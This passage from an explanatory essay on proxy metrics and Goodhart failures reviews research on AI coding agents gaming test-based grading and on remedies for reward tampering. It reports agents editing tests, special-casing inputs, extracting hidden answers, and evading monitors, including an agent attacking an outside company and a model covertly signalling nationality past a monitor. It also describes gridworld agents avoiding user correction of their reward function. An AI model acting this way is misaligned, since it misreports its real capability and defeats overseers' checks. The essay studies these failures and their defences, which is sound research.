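The fragility rate can also misclassify groups, because it compares the proxy (viewing time) in each group with the long-term effect across all users. Suppose a change keeps most users for longer, but heavy users watch more videos for a few weeks and then leave. Viewing time rises among heavy users and the overall long-term effect is positive, so PROXIMA counts the group as safe, although the proxy is wrong about it. If viewing time and retention both fell in that group, PROXIMA would flag it although the proxy was right. Comparing the proxy with the long-term effect *in the same group* would correct both mistakes, provided the groups were large enough to estimate it.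 Amudala chose the overall effect because a company usually makes one decision for all its users. The method also doesn't correct for the number of groups it checks, so some of the flags will be due to chance.

With a varied collection of real tests, a score of this kind could still identify proxies that often move in the wrong direction. Amudala cites an evaluation at Netflix that used 1,098 test arms from 200 A/B tests. Predictions from 14 days of data agreed with the 63-day results in about 95% of cases, and the later results supported 79% of the changes that Netflix would have launched based on the predictions. This is good evidence about the kinds of change Netflix had tried.

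Past tests are weaker evidence about changes that teams would make once the company judged them by the proxy, because most were attempts to improve the product and few may have tried to raise the proxy regardless of other effects. A company can run such a test on purpose. For example, it can send some users frequent reminders that bring them back to the site without giving them anything new, then wait the full year to see who stays.

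## A worked case: coding agents graded by tests

A coding agent is a language model that can read and edit files and run commands. Developers often grade one by giving it a programming task and running tests on the code it writes. Each test runs the code on some input and checks the result against an expected value. The measurement M is the share of tests that pass, and the target T is software that does what the user asked for.

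Researchers once saw little danger of AI systems driving such a measurement without its target. In *Goodhart Taxonomy*, Garrabrant wrote that he could think of no good AI example of causal failure, and that AI systems could easily avoid such errors even where they might arise. Five years later, *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* didn't expect adversarial failure in its experiments because its models were "not powerful enough to implement adversarial strategies". It warned that later systems might be powerful enough, and that its fitted curves might then break down.

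Also, those models could affect their score only through the text of an answer, which a reward model judged. A coding agent often works on the same computer that stores its tests, so it can change far more than its answer.

### The graph of a test score

An auditor who works backwards from the share of passed tests first reaches the scoring program, which runs the tests and counts the passes. Each pass depends on what the code returns, what value the test expects and how the computer compares the two. Correct code returns the expected values, but so does code an agent has written to handle only the tested inputs. Writing such code is easier for an agent that knows the expected values, so the auditor adds a node for what the agent knows.

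When she works forwards from the agent's actions, she finds these paths:

| Path | Does it touch the target? | Who can reach it? | What would reveal it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing correct code | Yes | Any agent with the skill | The code also passes new tests |
| Changing the test files | No | Agents with permission to edit them | Comparing the files with a saved copy |
| Changing the scoring program or something it relies on | No | Agents that share a computer with it | Scoring the code again on a clean computer |
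| Finding out the expected outputs and returning them | No | Agents that can read the answers or saw them in training | A record of what the agent read; new inputs |
| Copying an existing solution | Yes, but without showing any skill | Agents with internet access, the project's history or a memory of the solution | A record of what the agent read; tasks with no published solution |
| Fitting the code to the visible tests | Partly or not at all | Any agent that can see the tests | Hidden tests of the same requirements |

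Whether copying is a bypass path depends on the target. A company that only wants a working program may accept a copied one, but a researcher who wants to know how well the agent can program learns little from it. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, the firm Artificial Analysis dropped the benchmark SWE-bench Pro after finding that some models had copied solutions from the projects' records of past changes.

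*ProgramBench* (2026), in which models rebuild existing programs, tested this path by giving the models internet access and telling them not to cheat. Nine language-model judges voted on whether each attempt involved cheating. For the three stronger models, a majority flagged 20–36% of tasks, mostly because the model had looked up the source code. The judges disagreed on 40–57% of these models' tasks, so the true rates could be quite different.

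### Tests that no correct program can pass

A pass on an ordinary test doesn't show which path the agent took. In *ImpossibleBench*, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) closed the path through the target by changing the tests of existing tasks to contradict the written specification. For example, if a function should return 2 for a certain input, the changed test might require 3. In "one-off" tasks they changed one expected value, and in "conflicting" tasks they added a check that contradicted another. They told the agents to follow the specification, so any pass had to come from a bypass path. The office owner could run the same kind of test by setting up the monitor so that cleaning the room couldn't lower its figure, then watching whether the figure fell.

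They altered 103 short algorithm problems from a benchmark called LiveCodeBench and 349 tasks from SWE-bench, which uses real software projects with many files. OpenAI's GPT-5 passed 76% of the one-off SWE-bench tasks but only 2.9% of the one-off LiveCodeBench tasks. On conflicting SWE-bench tasks it passed 54%, compared with 50% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 and 49% for OpenAI's o3. These rates changed with the conditions:

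| Change in conditions | Conflicting tasks | Model | Passes before | Passes after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A strict prompt replaces a loose one | LiveCodeBench | GPT-5 | 92% | 1% |
| | LiveCodeBench | o3 | Over 85% | 33% |
| | SWE-bench | GPT-5 | 66% | 54% |
| | SWE-bench | Claude Opus 4.1 | 55% | 50% |
| The agent may stop and ask for a human | SWE-bench | GPT-5 | 54% | 9% |
| | SWE-bench | o3 | 49% | 12% |
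| The agent gets feedback and several submissions | SWE-bench | Average of all models | 33% | 38% |

All the prompts in the LiveCodeBench comparison told the model not to modify the tests. The strictest one also told it to stop and explain if a test contradicted the specification. The option to ask for a human helped much less with Claude Opus 4.1 than with the OpenAI models.

The models also differed in how they passed. On conflicting SWE-bench tasks, the Claude models and Qwen3-Coder edited the tests in over 79% of their passes. GPT-5 and o3 used four methods, each in more than 14% of their passes: editing the tests, special-casing the tested inputs, changing how results compare with expected values, and keeping a record of earlier calls so that the same input could give different results.

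Some of the SWE-bench tasks had broken test files. *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026), which reused the benchmark, left out 54 of 348 one-off tasks and 66 of 348 conflicting ones because their altered test files were broken, and some of those files didn't compile. Zhong and colleagues had checked that the original solution and an empty one both failed each altered task, but both would also fail if the test file were broken. Special-casing can't pass a test file that doesn't compile, and an agent that repairs one may not be cheating, so the published SWE-bench rates are somewhat uncertain. The fault affected only one LiveCodeBench task in each version.

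Newer models still pass some impossible tasks. *Truthgate* (Ghosh, 2026) tested three Claude models on the LiveCodeBench set. Sonnet 5.5 passed 39 of 180 tasks (21.7%), Opus 5.5 passed 5 of 180 (2.8%) and Haiku 5.5 passed 2 of 120 (1.7%). Sonnet passed 43% of the one-off tasks, all by writing special cases. No model passed a conflicting task, where a single special case can't satisfy both checks.

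Ghosh then added one sentence to Sonnet's instructions and reran 60 one-off tasks, 22 of which Sonnet had originally passed. Sonnet passed 8 when the sentence said an AI reviewer would read the transcript, 6 when it said a person would review the work, 6 when it was "This session is recorded." and 1 when it prohibited special-casing. Passes on the unaltered tasks didn't change measurably. The paper is a preprint by one author, and this experiment used a single model, but the reductions were large and statistically significant.

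In contrast, *Coding or Cheating?* (2026) concludes from an experiment with twenty tasks that recent Claude models no longer behave as early users reported. It tested one Claude model, Opus 4.8. Ghosh's result for the newer Sonnet 5.5 is a good reason not to extend that conclusion to other models and tasks. *Coding or Cheating?* also shows that the same action can be cheating in one task and ordinary work in another. Its detector flagged every model for inspecting the system's build configuration in a task that was to repair a build failure.

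### When honest work can succeed

An impossible task shows what an agent does when it can't succeed honestly. Most real tasks are possible, and there an agent may have no reason to take a bypass path. Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026), in *SpecBench*, studied 30 such tasks, from a small parser to an operating system kernel. The agents could see tests that checked each feature separately. Hidden tests checked whether the same features worked together, as the specification required. The researchers measured:

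gap = share of visible tests passed − share of hidden tests passed

All the agents scored close to perfect on the visible tests, but their scores on the hidden tests were lower and varied widely. With Claude Code, the gap averaged about 43–48 percentage points. The largest gaps grew with program size, with the 90th percentile rising about 27 points for each tenfold increase in lines of code, although size explained only about a fifth of the variation. Letting the agents revise their code for longer didn't reliably close the gap.

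In one run an agent wrote a 2,900-line "compiler" that had memorised the test inputs. Other gaps may have come from honest attempts by agents that couldn't get the features to work together. Zhao and colleagues call the whole gap reward hacking, but we can't tell from the gap alone which of the two caused it. A user who saw only the visible score would be misled either way.

The studies' results seem to conflict on which agents and tasks cause the most trouble. In *ImpossibleBench*, more capable models generally cheated more, and cheating was more common on tasks whose original versions were easier. In *SpecBench*, the gaps were wider for weaker models and larger programs, and in *Coding or Cheating?*, harder tasks tended to draw attempts from more models.

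The relative difficulty of honest work and cheating could explain this. On an impossible task, an agent can pass only by finding and using a bypass, and a capable agent is better at that, particularly in a program it understands easily. When a task is hard but possible, a capable agent can often do the work without the shortcut a weaker one needs. None of these studies tested this explanation directly, and they used different agents, tasks and definitions of cheating.

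### Sorting what the agents did

In *Terminal Wrench*, Bercovich, Segal and colleagues (2026) looked for bypass paths by telling three models to pass 1,860 tasks from public benchmarks without solving them as intended. They confirmed that 331 of the tasks (18%) could be passed this way, and published 3,632 successful *trajectories*, which are records of everything an agent did during an attempt. In 2,243 trajectories the code had no real logic, in 1,071 the agent made up the expected outputs, in 529 it read the checking program or the answers, and in 428 it replaced or altered system software. A trajectory could count in more than one category. These results show which paths exist, but not how often an agent would use them without being told to.

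*Cheap Reward Hacking Detection* relates these categories to the four kinds of Goodhart failure. It classes code without real logic and made-up outputs as extremal, reading the checking program as adversarial, and satisfying the letter of a task while violating its intent as causal. It claims that all eleven of Terminal Wrench's categories fit one of the four kinds, but it assigns only these four categories. The assignments rest on argument, and the paper leaves labelling each trajectory to future work.

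The extremal label is doubtful because honest solutions also get perfect test scores, so a perfect score isn't an extreme value here. If a developer picked the best-scoring program from several honest attempts, she would usually get working software. An agent that writes code to pass the tests without doing the task raises the score by a path that avoids the target, which is causal failure in Garrabrant's sense. The adversarial label describes the agent's motive, so an auditor would still need the causal graph to see that reading the checking program opens a path to the score through what the agent knows.

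*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) sorts such behaviour by what the model exploits: surface features of an answer, shortcuts in its reasoning, weaknesses of the evaluator, or the surrounding environment. It puts rewriting tests in the environment group. An auditor can match these groups to nodes in a graph fairly easily, although the groups too describe behaviour that researchers had already observed.

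*Cheap Reward Hacking Detection* is mostly about a small neural network that detects hacks from trajectories. Its AUROC fell from 0.947 to 0.621 when the researchers removed the agents' written reasoning and kept only their commands and the results. A version trained without the reasoning reached 0.763. The AUROC of Bercovich and colleagues' language-model judge fell less, from 0.97 to 0.92. But at a threshold that wrongly flagged 5% of honest trajectories, the judge caught 82% of hacks with the reasoning and 44% without it.

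Zhong and colleagues had similar trouble with large projects. Their monitors caught 86–89% of cheating on LiveCodeBench tasks but only 42–65% on SWE-bench tasks. In one case, Claude Opus 4.1 had been asked to stop a program from using outdated settings, but it gave those settings priority because an altered test expected them. It explained this as backward compatibility, and the monitor accepted the explanation.

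### One model, three time horizons

Cheating can make a published result almost impossible to interpret. METR, which evaluates AI models, estimates a model's 50% time horizon, the length of task that the model completes half the time. Length here means how long the task takes a skilled person. In June 2026, METR reported that it had caught OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol cheating more often than any other public model it had tested with the same agent software (METR, 2026). METR counts exploiting a bug in the evaluation or using a prohibited strategy as cheating. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

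The estimated horizon depends on how METR scores these attempts:

| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | Not given; beyond the range METR considers reliable |

The lowest estimate puts the model roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*. The highest is more than twenty times as long. To choose between them, METR would need to know how the model would have done on the tasks it cheated on if cheating had been impossible. METR's usual method assumes the model would have failed them all, while counting the cheating attempts as successes assumes it would have passed them all. Leaving those attempts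 out removes the data for several of the long tasks that matter most to the estimate.

METR doesn't consider any of the three figures robust. Based on other benchmark scores and the long-term trend, it thought the model wasn't significantly ahead of its competitors in software and research tasks, which makes the highest estimate hard to believe. OpenAI supplied those scores and had to approve METR's post, though METR writes that it didn't change any conclusions as a result.

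In August 2026, METR reported that agents in another evaluation had attacked an outside company, apparently mainly to learn how the evaluation's scorer worked.

### Tests that fail correct code

Tests can also give a working program too low a score. In February 2026, OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* described that benchmark as increasingly contaminated, meaning that models may have seen its tasks or solutions in training. OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro instead. The best pass rate on SWE-bench Pro's 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months.

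OpenAI withdrew this recommendation in July, after an audit. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that an automated filter first flagged 286 suspicious tasks. A review by AI agents, with a researcher making the final decision, found 200 of them broken (27.4% of the benchmark). Experienced software engineers, five for each task, found 249 broken (34.1%). Overall, OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the benchmark is broken.

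Some tests required details that the instructions hadn't mentioned, so many correct programs failed them. Other tasks had prompts that left out requirements or pointed towards the wrong behaviour. The audit also found tests that checked so little that incomplete code could pass. The engineers named such weak tests as the main problem in 9.4% of all tasks, compared with 4.1% in the agent review.

The best pass rate appears to include some passes on tasks that were unfair to correct code. That rate, 80.3%, is about 587 tasks. If the engineers were right, only 482 tasks were sound, and about 69 others mainly had tests that checked too little. A model that passed all of these would still need about 36 passes on tasks with overly strict tests or faulty instructions to reach 587.

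A model might pass such a task by guessing the missing detail, working it out from nearby code, or remembering or copying the original solution, which contains it. An overly strict test can therefore favor a bypass path, because it rejects a working independent solution but accepts a copy of the original.

### What an auditor could have predicted

The table of paths at the start of this section includes behaviour that researchers have since observed, so it can't show by itself that an auditor would have predicted any of it. Experiments that open or close a path are better evidence. If an agent can't see the tests, it can't edit them or fit its code to them. When Zhong and colleagues hid the tests, passes on impossible tasks fell almost to zero, though legitimate performance on the original tasks also fell. Letting agents read the tests but not change them helped most with models such as Claude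 Opus 4.1, which had mainly edited tests. Agents could still write code that special-cased the tests. An auditor could have predicted both results from the arrows.

*Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (2026) also specified the paths in advance. It planted two known types of opportunity, a hidden solution and readable tests, in a benchmark of 89 tasks to detect whether agents used them. Because the benchmark detects only the use of planted opportunities, it can't reveal a path that the researchers hadn't thought of.

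Other paths were added to the graph only after agents had used them. Zhong and colleagues identified the agents' four methods by reading transcripts. An auditor could have found the path through the comparison by asking what determines whether two values count as equal, since the agent writes the code that supplies one of them. But that path is easier to notice after an agent has used it. Bercovich and colleagues found that the exploits in their dataset were specific to each task, so one general graph probably would not have included them all.

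The arrows also don't show how often an agent will use a path. A different prompt cut GPT-5's rate from 92% to 1% without changing any arrow. The auditor has to judge gain, reach, ease of discovery and effort separately, and even then she probably would not have predicted such a large drop.

A label such as "hidden" can also lead an auditor to overlook a causal path. In one of METR's tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol used its intermediate submissions to reveal information about the hidden tests. An auditor who had removed every path through knowledge of the tests, because the agent couldn't open the files, would have had to restore those paths.

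## Removing the paths or the reason to use them

Once an owner knows which bypass paths the building manager might use, she can cut off his access to them, stop paying him for using them, or keep him from knowing what she will measure. Most of these remedies remove an arrow from the causal graph. Many also add a node, such as a key or a person who gives approval, that the manager may be able to influence.

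### Cutting off access

The simplest remedy for the inlet filter is a locked grille. It removes the arrow from the manager's actions to the air at the inlet, and it costs little more than the grille and somebody trustworthy to keep the key. But the manager may then turn to the next cheapest path. In the earlier example, he got a bonus of 1 for each point by which the figure fell, and each unit of filtering took 0.2 in effort. Suppose each unit of the badly placed fan takes the same effort. These are his options for lowering the figure from 40 to 25:

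| Action | Units | Effort | Bonus less effort | Room air afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inlet filter | 15 | 3 | 12 | 40 |
| Fan | 30 | 6 | 9 | 46 |
| Room filters | 150 | 30 | −15 | 25 |

An owner who closes only the most obvious path can end up with dirtier air than if she had left it open. When the inlet is open, the manager filters it and the air stays at 40, but if it is locked, he switches on the fan and the air gets worse.

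She can stop the fan from affecting the figure by moving the monitor closer to the target, such as to one of the room's twenty desks. The monitor then samples air that somebody breathes, and the arrow from the air near the vent to the figure disappears. But the manager could put a small filter beside that desk. If each unit lowers that desk's level by 1 and doesn't affect the other desks, 15 units give him the same net gain of 12 as the inlet filter did, but lower the average level across the twenty desks by only 0.75.

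Hiding the tests from coding agents and automating China's air monitors suggest that cutting off access works against the path it targets. But the agents did worse on their original tasks, and later evidence of collusion in China suggests that a new path had opened.

### Approval before the consequences

Sometimes the optimiser can influence every channel that carries feedback to it, so the owner has nothing to lock. *REALab* (Kumar, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) describes a simulated world for studying this problem. Most simulators deliver rewards through a channel that the agent's actions can't affect, so tampering can't occur in them. REALab instead stores each reward as the distance between two blocks, which the agent can push or throw. Moving one block corrupts the stored value temporarily, and moving the other corrupts it permanently. Kumar and colleagues suggest testing an agent design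 in REALab before using it where real tampering is possible.

*Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) uses REALab to test a method that makes two changes to ordinary reinforcement learning. First, a supervisor scores actions by how good she expects their long-term consequences to be, and the agent learns to choose actions with high scores without adding up later rewards. Second, the agent picks two actions at each step, independently and with the same probabilities. It carries out one, asks the supervisor to score the other, and learns only from that score.

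Suppose an agent can either clean a room, which the supervisor scores at 5, or tamper, which she scores at 0. Tampering also adds 20 to the score the agent receives at that step. At first, the agent chooses each action half the time.

| Action | True score | Average score if the agent asks about the action it takes | Average score with decoupling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 5 | 5 | 15 |
| Tamper | 0 | 20 | 10 |

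The agent learns to tamper without decoupling. Decoupling makes tampering inflate both averages by 10, so the average for cleaning stays 5 higher and the agent learns to clean.

The general proof is short. Let k be the action the agent asks about, δ(k) its true score, c the corruption, and g(k) the adjustment to the agent that makes k more likely. The average update is:

E[(δ(k) + c) g(k)] = E[δ(k) g(k)] + E[c] E[g(k)]

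The equation holds because c depends on the action the agent carried out, which is independent of k. The last term is zero because the probabilities of the actions always add up to 1, so the adjustments cancel on average. This leaves the update the agent would have received without corruption. Decoupling has removed the arrow from an action to the corruption of its own score.

The proof assumes that tampering changes every score by the same amount. Uesato and colleagues consider this too strong for many real settings, because an action might raise only its own score. In the example, suppose tampering adds 20 only when the agent has asked about tampering. If the agent tampers half the time, the average score for tampering is 10, which is above 5. If it tampers less than a quarter of the time, the average stays below 5 and the agent still learns to clean. Uesato and colleagues suspect that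 their method may still work when the assumption fails, for reasons like this, but they leave the analysis to later work.

In the main experiment, an agent collected small apples worth 1 and could unlock a door to a large apple worth 10. An episode counted as tampering if the true and observed feedback ever differed by more than 10.

| Agent | Episodes with tampering | Average return |
|---|---|---|
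| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 78% | 1.0 |
| The same, with a penalty for detected tampering | 84% | 1.2 |
| Approval, Q-learning | 26% | 9.5 |
| Decoupled approval, Q-learning | 12% | 11.9 |
| Approval, policy gradients | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval, policy gradients | 6% | 13.7 |
| Ordinary reinforcement learning with secure rewards | 6% | 14.8 |

The agent in the last row had nothing to gain by moving the blocks, so its 6% probably reflects accidental collisions. Most of the improvement over ordinary reinforcement learning came from approval alone. Agents with approval but no decoupling didn't go looking for the blocks, but they still tampered when they found them while collecting apples.

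The second row shows the risk of using a detector as a penalty. The detector had caught tampering by an ordinary agent it hadn't seen before. An agent trained against the detector learned to move the two blocks alternately, a little at a time, and tampered undetected in 46% of episodes.

These results date from 2020 and come from a game-like task, so they are only indirect evidence about language models. The approval came from a network that had already learned the task from secure rewards, so the supervisor was unusually well informed. Training took about 100 million steps, far more than people could score one by one. A human supervisor would also have to imagine the effects of actions that the agent never carried out.

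The owner can use part of the idea by asking the manager to propose changes and paying him according to her opinion of them, before anyone sees a new figure. This removes the arrow from the figure to his pay, but adds one from his description of a change to her opinion of it, so he might present the inlet filter as an upgrade to the room's filtration. She would also have to check that he did the work, since she approves it before he starts.

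### Paying for some effects and not others

In *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022) train an agent only on those effects of its actions that travel along permitted paths. They call a variable *delicate* if it is hard to specify a reward for and easy to harm by deliberate influence, such as a person's political beliefs. Their method calculates the reward for an action a as:

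U(a, Z_ā)

Here ā is a default action, and Z_ā is the value the delicate variables would have taken after the default. The agent gets credit for all other effects of a. In the graph, the method removes every arrow into Z from the agent's actions and from the ordinary variables they affect. No directed path then leads from the action to Z, so by the incentive criterion the agent has no instrumental control incentive on Z.

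In one of their examples, an agent wants to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long route earns 1 and the short route earns 10, but a person is standing on the short route, and the agent can push them into a river. An ordinary agent pushes the person and collects 10. The path-specific agent calculates its reward as though the person would stay there whatever the agent did, so it takes the long route. If the person falls in for some other reason, it takes the short route.

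Suppose the manager runs 50 units of room filtering and 10 of inlet filtering, which brings the figure from 40 to 25. An owner who treats the inlet as delicate would work out that the figure would have been 35 without the inlet filter, and pay him for 5 points instead of 15. She needs to know how much inlet filtering he used and what each unit does. She would still pay him for using the fan, because the method protects only the variables she treats as delicate.

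The calculation is harder when actions have effects over several steps. The ordinary variables after the first action must then take two values at once, one for their permitted effect on the reward and another for their effect on Z. No experiment can set a variable to two values in the same case. Farquhar and colleagues therefore rely on simulation with further assumptions, or on approximations such as holding Z at its current value. (They describe decoupled approval as a special case of their framework, with the agent's own policy as the default.)

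The method removes the agent's reason to influence a variable, but the agent may still influence it by accident. Farquhar and colleagues tested the method on a simulated recommender whose users became more interested in whatever it showed them. Path-specific training slowed the drift in users' preferences but didn't stop it, and even random recommendations changed the preferences somewhat. The training did no meaningful harm to accuracy and took less than 15% longer. The method makes an agent safe only if the delicate variable is what Farquhar and colleagues call *stable*, meaning that side effects are unlikely to harm it, and they acknowledge that stability seems hard to prove.

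### Rewarding one step at a time

Tampering often takes several steps. The manager might buy an inlet filter on Monday, fit it on Tuesday and collect the benefit for the rest of the month. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, try to remove the reason for such plans from the training of AI agents. The name stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". Ordinary reinforcement learning credits each action with its own reward and all the later ones, whereas MONA uses only:

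credit for an action = its immediate reward + the overseer's approval

The approval is an estimate of how useful the action will be later. The agent can therefore learn to prepare for the future, but only in ways that make sense to the overseer.

*MONA* proves that when a MONA agent chooses an action, it has a control incentive on the state that the action immediately produces, the immediate reward and the approval, but not on later states or rewards. An ordinary agent has a control incentive on all of those later states and rewards too. The proof applies the incentive criterion. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a directed path runs from the action through each later state to a reward that counts towards the action. In MONA, later rewards don't count towards the action, so the paths through later states no longer end at a utility node.

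This works in training because the algorithm determines which rewards to credit to each action. It wouldn't work on the office manager. If the owner paid him every evening for that day alone, he'd still know on Monday that a filter would raise his pay on Wednesday.

Farquhar and colleagues compared MONA with ordinary reinforcement learning in three settings, using the same rewards for both methods:

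- **Writing tests and code.** A language model wrote ten tests for a programming problem, then wrote code and got a reward for passing its own tests. Another model checked that the tests were correct but not that they covered the problem. With ordinary training, the model learned to write very simple tests, and its code did badly on better tests that the researchers had held back. With MONA it earned less measured reward but wrote better code. The researchers trained ten runs of each.
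- **Reviewing loans.** A model rewrote each application without the applicant's nationality, then made a decision from the rewritten version. In the artificial data, the applicant's cash flow pointed to the correct decision 70% of the time and nationality did so every time. With ordinary training, the model learned to signal nationality through the tone of its summary, for example by describing the same finances more critically for an English applicant than for a Welsh one. The monitor almost never noticed. With MONA, the model scored about as well as possible without using nationality, and changing the nationality didn't affect its performance.
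- **Pushing blocks past a camera.** An agent earned 1 for pushing a block into a hole, and the task ended when a camera saw the block go in. An agent that planned far enough ahead used one block to hide the hole from the camera and then pushed both in. A MONA agent pushed in one.

The researchers designed these settings to produce hacks that take several steps, so the results don't show how often such hacks occur elsewhere. The two language-model tasks had only two steps each. In another setting, two agents bid against each other in auctions, and the researchers expected ordinary training to teach them to collude. It didn't, so the comparison was inconclusive.

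The lower scores in the first two tasks don't count against MONA, because the extra reward came from cheating. Its real drawback is that an agent won't learn a good strategy if the overseer can't see why it is good. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of a 2016 move by the Go program AlphaGo that baffled top players and turned out to be brilliant. If the overseer's estimates are perfect, MONA finds the best policy. If they reflect how well an expert would do from that point on, the agent does at least as well as the expert. Any improvement on the expert depends on how much the overseer can recognise.

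MONA also doesn't prevent cheating within a single step. In the coding task, a model could still write code that simply returned the expected outputs. The theorem concerns incentives, so an agent may still find a multi-step hack by accident. Richard Ngo had already questioned myopic training in 2020 because a model might learn to pursue longer-term goals that its training doesn't directly reward. Farquhar and colleagues themselves thought MONA was probably unnecessary for the systems of 2025 and recommended better monitoring first.

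The approval node needs particular care because approval that depends on the outcome can restore the path that MONA removed. In one version of the loan task, the researchers let a frozen copy of the model finish each case and used the result as the approval. The agent soon learned to signal nationality to the copy. Asking a better forecaster can also restore the path. If the overseer set up a prediction market, traders might notice the hidden signal, correctly predict a high reward and so lead her to approve the hack. Farquhar and colleagues expect that the overseer's own prediction of an action's value will often be the best choice.

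### Changing what the reward depends on

The manager might leave the monitor alone and alter the spreadsheet that turns its figures into a bonus. The owner could prevent this by calculating every bonus with a copy she saved at the start. Everitt and colleagues analyse a similar remedy for AI agents, in which the agent uses its current reward function to evaluate every future state in its plan. Changing the function later then adds nothing to the reward the agent plans for. The analysis assumes that the reward function doesn't directly affect the rest of the world, carries no information about what will happen next, and scores states of the world without regard to its own settings.

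In their example, the reward function wrongly rewards rocks at first. If the agent passes the user, the user corrects the function to reward diamonds. The agent can also change the rewards itself by stepping on switches.

| Agent | What it does |
|---|---|
| Ordinary agent | Switches on the rewards for both rocks and diamonds, then collects both |
| Uses its current reward function, and expects its later choices to follow any changed function | Avoids the user and the switches, and collects rocks |
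| Uses its current reward function, and plans as though it will always do so | Doesn't avoid the user or use the switches, and collects diamonds |

The agent in the second row has a new reason to interfere, because a correction would make its later choices worse by its current standard. The agent in the third row has no such reason and doesn't need the assumption about information. Everitt and colleagues point out that the choice depends on whether it matters more to protect the reward function from accidents or to let the user change it.

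Another remedy is to reward the agent according to the reward function that would have resulted if it had followed a fixed, safe policy. The agent can't change that hypothetical function, but it may still gain by learning more about it, which could lead it to question the user forcefully. The function can also take a lot of computation to work out.

All of this protects the reward function but not its inputs. The gridworld agent from earlier covered its view with pictures of diamonds without changing the reward function. The remedies for that case base the reward on the agent's history or beliefs.

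A history-based reward uses the whole record of what the agent saw and did. For example, it could count a diamond only if the record shows the agent pushing it into the goal area. This works only if the record is secure and honest work and tampering leave different records. In practice, someone also has to decide how to score every possible history, and a task of twenty steps with four possible moves at each step already has about 1.1 trillion sequences of moves. A designer would therefore have to train a model to score histories from examples, and the agent might find histories that the model scores wrongly.

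A belief-based reward uses the agent's own estimate of the world. An agent that has covered its view with pictures may still estimate correctly that the goal area is empty, in which case the pictures bring it no reward. The estimate has to be accurate, and training mustn't push it towards whatever increases the reward, or the agent could come to overestimate the number of diamonds. This approach also requires finding the estimate among the model's internal activations, which is difficult, as the experiments on detecting tampering showed.

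### Changing what the optimiser knows

The owner can also weaken the arrow from her choice of measurement to the manager's choice of action. In *Building Less Flawed Metrics*, Manheim (2020) discusses three ways to do this: keeping the metric secret, randomising it, or choosing it after people have acted. He argues from examples and doesn't test the proposals by experiment.

A secret metric works best if people understand the goal but not how it is measured, because they can then do well only by pursuing the goal. If they don't understand the goal either, the rewards will seem arbitrary. Secrecy also makes the system seem less fair and can damage trust. Since people can gradually infer a secret metric from the rewards it produces, Manheim considers secrecy more useful for single-use metrics, such as school exams that are rewritten each year.

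An optimiser that can calculate may soon discover a secret formula. Suppose the bonus is a weighted sum of ten readings, and the owner keeps the weights secret but never changes them. A manager who knows the readings can work out all ten weights from the bonuses for ten months, if the readings differ enough from month to month.

Hiding a metric from an AI agent gives little protection if training still rewards the agent for scoring well on it. Developers can keep a separate metric out of training and use it once at the end, but if they repeatedly adjust the training until that metric improves, they are optimising it too.

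Randomisation can work even if the optimiser knows the rule. Suppose a technician measures one of the twenty desks each day, chosen at random after the manager has placed his filters. If the manager has lowered the level at one desk by 15, the expected reading falls by 15/20 = 0.75, as much as the average level across the desks. The same is true of any other change he makes to the air, because each desk is equally likely to be chosen. The small filter now gains him 0.75 on average but still takes 3 in effort, so he has no reason to use it.

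The manager still has no reason to clean the room either, because each point takes him 2 in effort and earns him 1. The owner has to raise the bonus above 2 per point. She should close the low-effort paths first, because a higher bonus would also make it more profitable to filter the inlet.

The draw takes up the technician's time, and the manager may think it unfair that his pay depends partly on luck. It also adds a path to the measurement through whoever makes the draw. Polluters in the United States could adapt to the six-day monitoring schedule because the EPA had published it in advance.

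Randomising the *weights* of several measurements helps less. Manheim notes that random weights make gaming less rewarding but also fit the goal less closely than weights chosen for it. A training process that goes through many draws of the weights will respond mainly to their average, so it will optimise much the same thing as it would with fixed weights.

If the owner chooses the metric afterwards, she can discard any reading that looks manipulated, and the manager knows this in advance. But he has to wait for feedback, and he may suspect her of choosing whatever suits her. He also gains a reason to influence her choice. Manheim recommends leaving only parts of the metric, such as the weights, to be chosen afterwards, and having somebody who isn't directly involved choose them.

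### Redrawing the graph after each change

After every change, the auditor should redraw the graph to include the remedy and rerun the path test. Suppose the owner has locked the inlet, hired a technician to measure a randomly chosen desk, and started paying part of the bonus for proposals she approves in advance. The new graph needs nodes for the person who keeps the key, the technician, the random choice of desk, and the owner's opinion of each proposal.

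In this graph, one bypass path may run through the technician to the figure, if the manager can influence him. Another runs from the wording of a proposal through the owner's opinion to the bonus. The owner's approval is now a measurement whose target is the proposal's effect on the air.

The auditor can test that measurement as the owner tested the monitor. She can ask somebody to write equally persuasive proposals for changes that clean the room's air and changes that don't, then check whether the owner can tell them apart. If the owner approves both kinds equally often, the manager can earn that part of the bonus without cleaning the air.
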